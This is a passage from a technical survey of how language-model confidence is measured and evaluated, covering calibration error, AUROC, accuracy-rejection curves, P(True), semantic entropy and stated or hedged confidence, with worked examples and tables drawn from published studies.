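skill = 1 − Brier score / reference Brier score

Relative to a reference forecast of always 70%, forecasting either 95% or 15% has a skill of 0.96, and always forecasting 90% has a skill of −0.19. But dividing by a reference score generally makes a proper score improper, which means a forecaster may be able to improve their expected score by misreporting their confidence. For the Brier score, this possible gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

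### Separating right answers from wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. The area has a simpler meaning, which Gneiting and Walz (2019) explain in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

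AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the model gives every answer the same confidence, every pair is a tie and counts as half, so AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5, the value expected from random confidence scores. If it gives each right answer 95% and each wrong answer 15%, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs, so AUROC is 1.

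AUROC ignores the level of confidence. A model that assigned 2% confidence to its right answers and 1% to its wrong ones would also have an AUROC of 1, although anyone who took those figures literally would discard all its answers. Gneiting and Walz therefore describe AUROC as a measure of potential, because even when the order is right, someone may still have to convert the numbers into usable probabilities.

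An accuracy-rejection curve shows what a user gains by discarding the least confident answers. If the user rejects a fraction r of them, the height of the curve is

accuracy(r) = right answers kept / all answers kept

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) proposed these curves in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, with medical predictions in mind, where making no prediction may be safer than making a doubtful one. A user can read off how many answers to reject to reach a required accuracy, or what accuracy results from rejecting a given number. If seven correct answers have 95% confidence and three wrong ones have 15%, the curve starts at 70% and reaches 100% once the three wrong answers are rejected. If every answer has the same confidence, the user has no basis for choosing which to reject.

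An accuracy-rejection curve depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence identifies the cases to reject, because the curve starts at the accuracy without rejection. Two curves can cross, as in one of Nadeem and colleagues' simulations. One classifier was about 87% accurate without rejection and another about 85%, but the second was more accurate when both rejected half the cases. The area under the curve, a common summary, doesn't show whether two curves cross. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that the area, like AUROC, depends on the order of the confidences but not on their values, so it can't detect poor calibration.

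### Perfect calibration can be useless

| Stated confidence | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% if right, 15% if wrong | 0.08 | +0.01 | 0.0085 | 1 |

If a model gets seven of ten answers right and gives each one 70% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the scores don't show which three answers are wrong. Anyone who knows a model's average accuracy can get a perfect ECE this way, by attaching that average to every answer. If the model instead gives 95% to the right answers and 15% to the wrong ones, its ECE is worse, even though the scores identify every error.

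Brier pointed out that a close match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful weather forecasts are. The most useful forecasts are near 0% or 100%, and a forecaster may seldom make them.

A constant confidence is also calibrated only for a particular mix of questions. If the model in the example got 40% right on a harder set, its constant 70% confidence would be 30 points too high. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou give this dependence on the test questions as one reason they consider calibration an insufficient standard.

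None of the other scores measures whether a model gives the same confidence when someone rewords the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often failed that test, or barely changed their confidence when the meaning of the answer changed.

### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Two research groups can compute different ECEs from the same answers if they use different bins. Wide bins hide errors because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out inside them. If a single bin covered the whole range, the confidences of 95% and 15% would average 71%, against an accuracy of 70%, and ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.01. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that even 15 bins, a common choice, gave an ECE that was too low for some models and datasets.

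Narrow bins make expected calibration error (ECE) overstate miscalibration. Each bin holds few answers, so its accuracy can differ from its average confidence by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers, each with 70% confidence and a 70% chance of being right. It will get exactly seven right only 27% of the time, and its ECE will average 0.11. With 1,000 such answers in the bin, the average falls to about 0.01.

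*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, because of this bias, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an upper limit on the bias and the number of bins that minimises it.

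Round numbers also cause a problem because they fall on the edges of bins. With ten bins, Guo and colleagues' formula puts 90% in the same bin as 85%, while Michael and colleagues' diagrams put it with 95%. Michael and colleagues also give claims of certainty, at exactly 100%, their own bin. If a model uses only a few different values, researchers can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin, though the measured accuracy for rarer values will be noisy.

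### Round numbers and ties

Models tend to use only a few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also concentrated on a few values, and both models still did so when they could reason first.

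When many answers have the same confidence score, a user has few thresholds to choose from. At one threshold, a user of Qwen would reject 23.6% of the answers, and the rest would be 97.9% accurate. At the next, the user would reject 39.7%, and the rest would be 98.7% accurate. A user who wanted 98% accuracy would have to reject the extra 16% of answers, even though the first threshold is only 0.1 percentage points short.

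Ties also affect the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, because they leave few known points and the area depends on how those points are joined. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between them. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next threshold. By convention, every curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user has rejected everything. If a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, the only points are the start, at 70%, and this artificial end. The stepwise area is 0.70 and the linear area is 0.85. The extra 0.15 is spurious, since rejecting tied answers at random wouldn't raise the expected accuracy.

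In their paper, published at the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics, Merdjanovska and colleagues showed that this choice can reverse a ranking. They compared five ways of getting a confidence from Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks:

| Confidence method | Linear area (rank) | Stepwise area (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement over four answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
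| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses requested | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token confidence | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Sampling agreement fell from first place to last. With four answers per question it can take at most four values, so it has the most ties. Token confidence has almost no ties, and its score did not change. Sampling agreement again fell from first to last with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token confidence was unavailable. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the code of several earlier studies, partly because a widely used software library has no dedicated function for this area. They recommend the stepwise method.

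Stepwise interpolation can be too strict, however, because it leaves out the option of rejecting only some of a tied group at random. About 140 tied answers lie between the two thresholds for the film reviews, and the published accuracies imply that about seven of them are wrong. Rejecting 23 of the tied answers at random would bring the expected accuracy to 98%, with only about 26% of all answers rejected.

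Straight lines between thresholds are the right choice for AUROC, because accepting a random half of a tied group admits, on average, half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, which is a point on the line. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe stepwise interpolation as the default for AUROC, but Gneiting and Walz define the curve with straight lines. If the curve were held flat between thresholds, a model that gave every answer the same confidence would have an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5.

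Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to break the ties. When the model writes "95", they replace each digit with an average of all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

If the model gave the tens digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the ones digit a 100% chance of being 5, the result would be 93 instead of 95. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

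On the film reviews, the number of different confidence values rose from eight to 630. Across the four tasks, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736 and AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer numbers were about as badly calibrated as the round ones. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user had to reject 28.1% of the answers, down from 39.7%. Breaking ties between the round numbers at random required rejecting slightly fewer, 26%, so at this accuracy level the finer numbers gave users more cutoffs to choose from but did not help them identify errors any better.

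## Confidence read from token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, either from the probability the model computes for each token it writes or by repeating a question to see whether the answer changes. With both methods, variation in wording can look like uncertainty about the fact, because the same fact can be worded in several ways.

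### The probability of the answer's tokens

The simplest token confidence is the probability of the whole answer, which was 0.06 for "Canis Major" in the earlier example. Each further token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score low even when they are right. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore used a length-normalised form in their study of 80 models:

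token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For "Canis Major" the length-normalised score is √0.06, or 0.24. But normalising can hide doubt about the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains a year with a probability of 30%, and the other nine tokens are practically certain. The product is 0.30, but the normalised score is 0.89. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, acknowledge that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

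Neither token probabilities nor repeated answers separate doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" 25%. On another question, it gives three different cities 40%, 30% and 25%. The top answer has 40% in both cases, but the model is almost certain of the first fact and very unsure of the second.

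Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem if the model only has to answer with a letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option in full.

### P(True): the model judges its own answer

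Kadavath and colleagues used the same idea to score open-ended answers. They showed a model the question and an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of (A), which they called P(True), as the score. The wording of the answer no longer affects the score directly, because the score is the probability of a single token in the verdict.

The tests covered models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school maths problems and short programs. When the prompt contained no solved examples from the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, often staying near 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Answers that scored above 50% were much more accurate than the rest, and this advantage grew with model size.

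Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, probably because a model tends to write answers that it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them improved scores on short-answer tasks, but helped less with long answers such as programs.

### P(IK): predicting whether the model knows

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has written any answer. Unlike P(True), it requires training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone.

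The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model did after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks. For scoring, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
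| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia alone transferred poorly to story completion. The predictor gave low scores to almost everything, so its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

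The predictor did respond to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it gave 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the predictor's training had included no such articles.

P(IK) seems to measure mostly how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what one model knows. Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models that had learned from different text, and compared them on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average score was only five to seven points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right.

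A high score can also come from a question that is easy to guess. In an example from a footnote in the paper, a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking at random.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that have the most common meaning. Farquhar and colleagues developed a related score, semantic entropy, to detect errors that change from one sample to the next. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. Their method has four steps:

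1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. **Group.** Another language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, they go into the same group.
3. **Weigh.** The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. A simpler version just counts the answers.
4. **Compute the entropy.** The formula, in which P(c) is the share of group c, is

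semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Suppose six of ten samples mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Nice. By simple counting, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. When answers are grouped by meaning, the entropy is the same whether the six Paris answers use one wording or six. Ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris have an entropy of zero with grouping, but ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if the software treats each wording as a different answer.

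Sampling agreement in the example is 60%. It would still be 60% if the other four answers all meant Lyon, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.67 nats, because it also depends on how much the minority answers vary in meaning. Agreement is a share between 0 and 1, so researchers can check its calibration directly, whereas entropy only ranks questions from more to less certain.

Both scores depend on how the software groups the answers. In one case, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

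### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, on five sets of questions. They graded one low-temperature answer per question and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Simplified P(IK) | 0.687 |

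The 0.10 gap between semantic entropy and entropy over wordings is good evidence that differences in wording obscured much of the signal. The comparison with P(True) is less likely to hold for current models, because the models tested are old and P(True) improved with model size in this study, while semantic entropy stayed about the same. The P(IK) baseline was also weaker than the original, since it trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values instead of retraining the whole model.

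Longer texts need more preparation, because two biographies of one person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the texts into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than P(True) did. But when the least certain 20% of claims were left out, accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with P(True).

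### Are base models calibrated over meanings?

A high AUROC doesn't show whether a meaning that appears in 70% of samples is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

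Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, though less accurate.

This is surprising because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, not for matching its confidence to its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the loss, the measure of error that pretraining reduces. Suppose that when 70% of a model's answers share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Counting only the choice between this meaning and all others, the average loss is

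−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model gave the meaning 60% instead, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so the model needs information about how its answers will divide between meanings before it writes any. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five base models to predict this division directly from a maths problem. Where the add-on predicted the division well, the model was also well calibrated.

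The theory implies that thinking before answering can break calibration, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its answer in advance. On school maths problems, base models were well calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one. Preference tuning also often broke calibration, usually by making models overconfident.

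Müller, Popovič and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). They compared four ways of measuring confidence on 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions, from models trained further after pretraining. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. The other three were P(True), stated confidence and a score built from token probabilities.

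The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if confidence is always 20 points too low. For multiple-choice questions, they also asked the model to judge each option separately and counted how often its verdicts agreed. This kind of agreement is easier to reach than giving the same answer repeatedly to an open question.

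### Hidden probabilities and repeated sampling

Token confidence and the standard form of P(True) need probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn them for its reasoning models, Google has disabled them for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic has never offered them. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned probabilities for the most likely first tokens, but the other closed services tested returned nothing usable. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes that services that do provide probabilities often list at most the top 20 candidates for each token.

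Farquhar and colleagues worked around this for GPT-4 by asking the true-or-false question ten times and counting the answers. Another option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on responses from seven models, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from those models. It also worked to some extent on responses from 13 models not included in its training data, which suggests that part of what it learned applies to models in general.

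Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require token probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer. The 21 short biographies required 2,700 extra answers, about 130 each, before any grouping. A small sample also gives a noisy score. If a model would give a particular answer 70% of the time, that answer's share will typically be off by about 14 points in a sample of ten and about six points in a sample of 50.

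Agreement can also be low when the model is right, because a question may have several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* that agreement fell as the number of correct answers rose.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in four open models, using trivia and science questions. They called an error consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models and question sets:

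| Score | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of these errors. Tan and colleagues selected them because all the samples agreed, so right answers could at best tie with them on this score. The drops for the other scores are more informative because those scores don't measure agreement between samples. These drops suggest that a consistent error also resembles a right answer in the model's token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its internal values.

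A well-calibrated model can still give some wrong answers consistently. If it answers 1,000 questions with 98% agreement on each, about 20 of the answers should be wrong. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repeated answers more likely than the usual temperature of 1 does.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. In tests of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as size increased, while other errors became much rarer. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

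A different model can help detect consistent errors, because these are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions through other models and trained classifiers on those models' internal values. A classifier using Llama-3.1-70B's values detected Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one using Qwen2.5-7B's own values. Some of that advantage may arise because the larger model can answer more of the questions correctly.

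## Asking a model how sure it is

Users can ask a model how sure it is of an answer even when the service hides token probabilities. This takes much less compute than sampling the answer ten times. But the model generates its stated confidence by predicting tokens, like the rest of its output, so a stated "90%" may not match the probability of the answer's tokens or the chance that the answer is right.

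### Training GPT-3 to state a confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. They grouped about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions by type and number of digits, measured how often GPT-3 was right in each group, and used that accuracy as the confidence label for every question in the group. If GPT-3 got 61% of one group of subtraction questions right, every example in that group ended with "61%", however easy the particular numbers were.

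They then tested the model on two other kinds of arithmetic. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Confidence score | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token confidence, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

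The first comparison of stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities had no overall winner. A request for any prime number below 208 has dozens of right answers, so the token probability is split among them, while the model's stated confidence can stay high. On multiplication and division, where each question has one right answer, both scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence, which did no better than assigning every answer the same number.

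GPT-3's stated confidence was too low on the questions with several answers. It had learned to state its confidence on questions where its median accuracy was 21%, but its median accuracy on these was 65%. Lin and colleagues also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on 10,000. Five confidence words, from "lowest" to "highest", worked about as well as numbers, and meaningless labels worked slightly better than the words. The model apparently learned what the labels meant mostly from the examples, rather than from their ordinary meaning.

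### Forms of request

By 2023, chat models could state a confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five of them on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their basic request asked for the model's best guess and, on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, how probable it was that the guess was right. The table shows how the form of the request changed the ECE of GPT-3.5:

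| Request | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess with its probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| A guess, then a second message asking for its probability | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| An explanation and a guess, then a second message asking for the probability | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| A guess with a phrase, such as "Almost certain" | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
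| For comparison: sampling agreement over ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |

Asking for four guesses helped most. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. Asking for four guesses mainly improved the overall level of the stated probabilities, and did less for how they ranked the answers. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which depends on that ranking, rose slightly on trivia and science but fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. Rescaling the single-guess probabilities with one parameter, fitted on a fifth of the questions, had much of the same effect, cutting the science ECE from 0.234 to 0.084. On trivia, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, asking for four guesses raised its ECE from 0.024 to 0.041.

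The researchers scored the phrases by converting them to numbers using a survey of 123 people. They also tried replacing those numbers with GPT-3.5's actual accuracy when it used each phrase on other questions. ECE then fell from 0.166 to 0.064 on science and from 0.306 to 0.125 on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 therefore used the phrases fairly consistently, but its accuracy when it said "likely" did not match the probability that people in the survey gave the word.

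*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including GPT-4, on reasoning and professional knowledge. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was much lower.

Researchers have also tried other forms of request. In one, they show the model the question and a possible answer in a separate chat session and ask how likely that answer is to be correct, on the theory that people spot other people's errors more easily than their own. In another, the model breaks the problem into steps and gives a confidence for each, and these are multiplied together. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or 77%, so this method lowers the overall confidence even if the model is overconfident at every step. Such requests could reduce calibration error considerably, though they helped stronger models less,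 and no method was best throughout. Telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard, although sampling several answers and measuring their agreement helped more with this.

### One answer rated at 5% and at 95%

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested whether the wording of the question changes the confidence a model reports. It had nine models each rate the same answer in response to seven requests. Three asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10). Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", once as a plain list and once with a letter for each phrase.

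GPT-4o correctly named Kiki as the frog in the children's programme *Hector's House*. On a common scale, its seven confidence ratings for that answer were 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.95. The researchers assigned 0.05 to "Highly Unlikely" and 0.95 to "Almost certain", so the lowest and highest ratings probably came from the same list of phrases in two formats.

This is an unusually bad case. Across all nine models, the seven ratings of an answer had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. It was 0.05 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.25 for OLMo-7B, the smallest model. Changing the scale or the key word mattered less than switching to phrases. Models with up to 32 billion weights had the most trouble with the lettered list. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show whether a model states a different confidence when asked in another language.

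Stated confidence also changed too little when the answer changed. The study sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how much more confidence differed between groups than within them. Stated confidence scored 0.065, lower than both random numbers (0.091) and P(True) (0.229). Asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model stated 85% or 95% confidence in every answer it had sampled, including drama and reggae.

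### Asking about rival answers

This weakness can be tested directly by giving the model an answer and asking only for the probability that it is correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. Answers taken from unrelated questions got an average confidence of 18%, so the models were not simply approving everything.

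The wording of a correct answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, the models were 11 points more confident in the standard form of a name than in another accepted form. When Kim and Kang used the other form for the right answers, the models were slightly more confident in the wrong ones.

A stated 90% therefore means little until one knows what the model would state for the alternatives. DINCO, a correction method from 2025, uses this idea. The model first generates rival answers and then states its confidence in each one separately, without seeing the others. The software divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

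corrected confidence = stated confidence in the answer / total stated confidence in the answer and its rivals

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence that Bobby Paterson was the bassist of Love and Money, then gives 80% and 70% when asked separately about two other musicians. The total is 240%, so the corrected confidence is 90/240, or 37.5%. If it had given 5% for each of the others, the total would be 100% and the confidence would stay at 90%. DINCO then combines this figure with sampling agreement, which is evidence of how often the model would give the answer unprompted.

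Asking for four guesses at once also brings in alternatives, but the model sees them all and can adjust its numbers to fit. Asking about each guess separately shows whether the model would accept any plausible name. Dividing each confidence by the total makes sense only if no two answers can both be true. If a model were rightly sure that LeCun is a citizen of both France and the United States, the division would cut its confidence in each to 50%.

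### Confidence in the wording of the answer

People usually express uncertainty with hedges such as "probably" or "I think" rather than percentages, and models can do the same. Tao and colleagues compared hedges with stated numbers and token confidence in 80 models, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In one prompt, they asked the model for a short explanation (hedged where it was unsure), the letter of the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100. Another model then read the response without the number and rated how certain it sounded.

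Hedging did best on average, with ECE and AUROC both roughly 10% better than the next-best method. Individual models look different:

| Model | AUROC: token | AUROC: number | AUROC: hedges | ECE: token | ECE: number | ECE: hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Grok 3 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.183 |
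| Mistral-7B | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.760 | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.341 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.754 | 0.694 | 0.782 | 0.298 |

For the three large models, hedges and numbers were about equally good. The big advantage of hedging came from small models, and Tao and colleagues explain that it is misleading because these models often failed to follow the instructions. The rating model marked such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the score detected badly formed responses as well as expressed doubt. The researchers also dropped 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence level from them.

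Token confidence was at a disadvantage too, because it averaged over the explanation as well as the letter of the answer.

Several of the same researchers then studied hedging in free-text answers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 human ratings of how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded, and used them to train a small model that gives a sentence a confidence score. Its typical error on the test sentences was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But the researchers had kept only about 12,800 of the ratings, discarding those too far from the average for each confidence level, so ordinary readers disagree more than these errors suggest. They say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

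They then measured how well hedges separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Refusals counted as zero confidence (figures are AUROC):

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.560 |

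When GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick were asked a plain question, their wording gave readers practically no clue to which answers were wrong. Telling the models to hedge helped all of them, but it helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more than GPT-5. Claude's hedges were also far more informative than its numerical confidence ratings, while the reverse was true of GPT-5. Measuring stated confidence by hedges alone or numbers alone would therefore misjudge one of the two models.

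These scores compare hedges with correctness. A hedge can also be faithful or unfaithful to the model's own uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by how much its sampled answers vary. According to Tao and colleagues, Yona and colleagues found in 2024 that hedges did not match this variation, whatever the prompt. Both findings can be true, because a model that hedges whenever a question looks obscure will hedge more on its wrong answers, even if its hedges don't follow the variation in its samples.

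Training can bring the two closer. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, computed the semantic entropy of each set of answers, and trained the model on sentences hedged to match. On plain questions from NQ-Open, a different dataset, the AUROC of the model's hedges rose from 0.501 to 0.733, and ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.284. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, AUROC rose only from 0.479 to 0.577, and ECE stayed very high, at 0.755.

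### Why studies disagree about stated and token confidence

Studies that set stated confidence against a score based on probabilities have reached conflicting results:

| Study | Compared with stated numbers | Better calibrated | Better at separating right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, GPT-4 | Share of ten sampled answers | Stated, on all three question sets | Mixed |
| Xiong and colleagues | Methods using internal information, such as token probabilities | Not compared here | Internal information (AUROC 0.605 against 0.522) |
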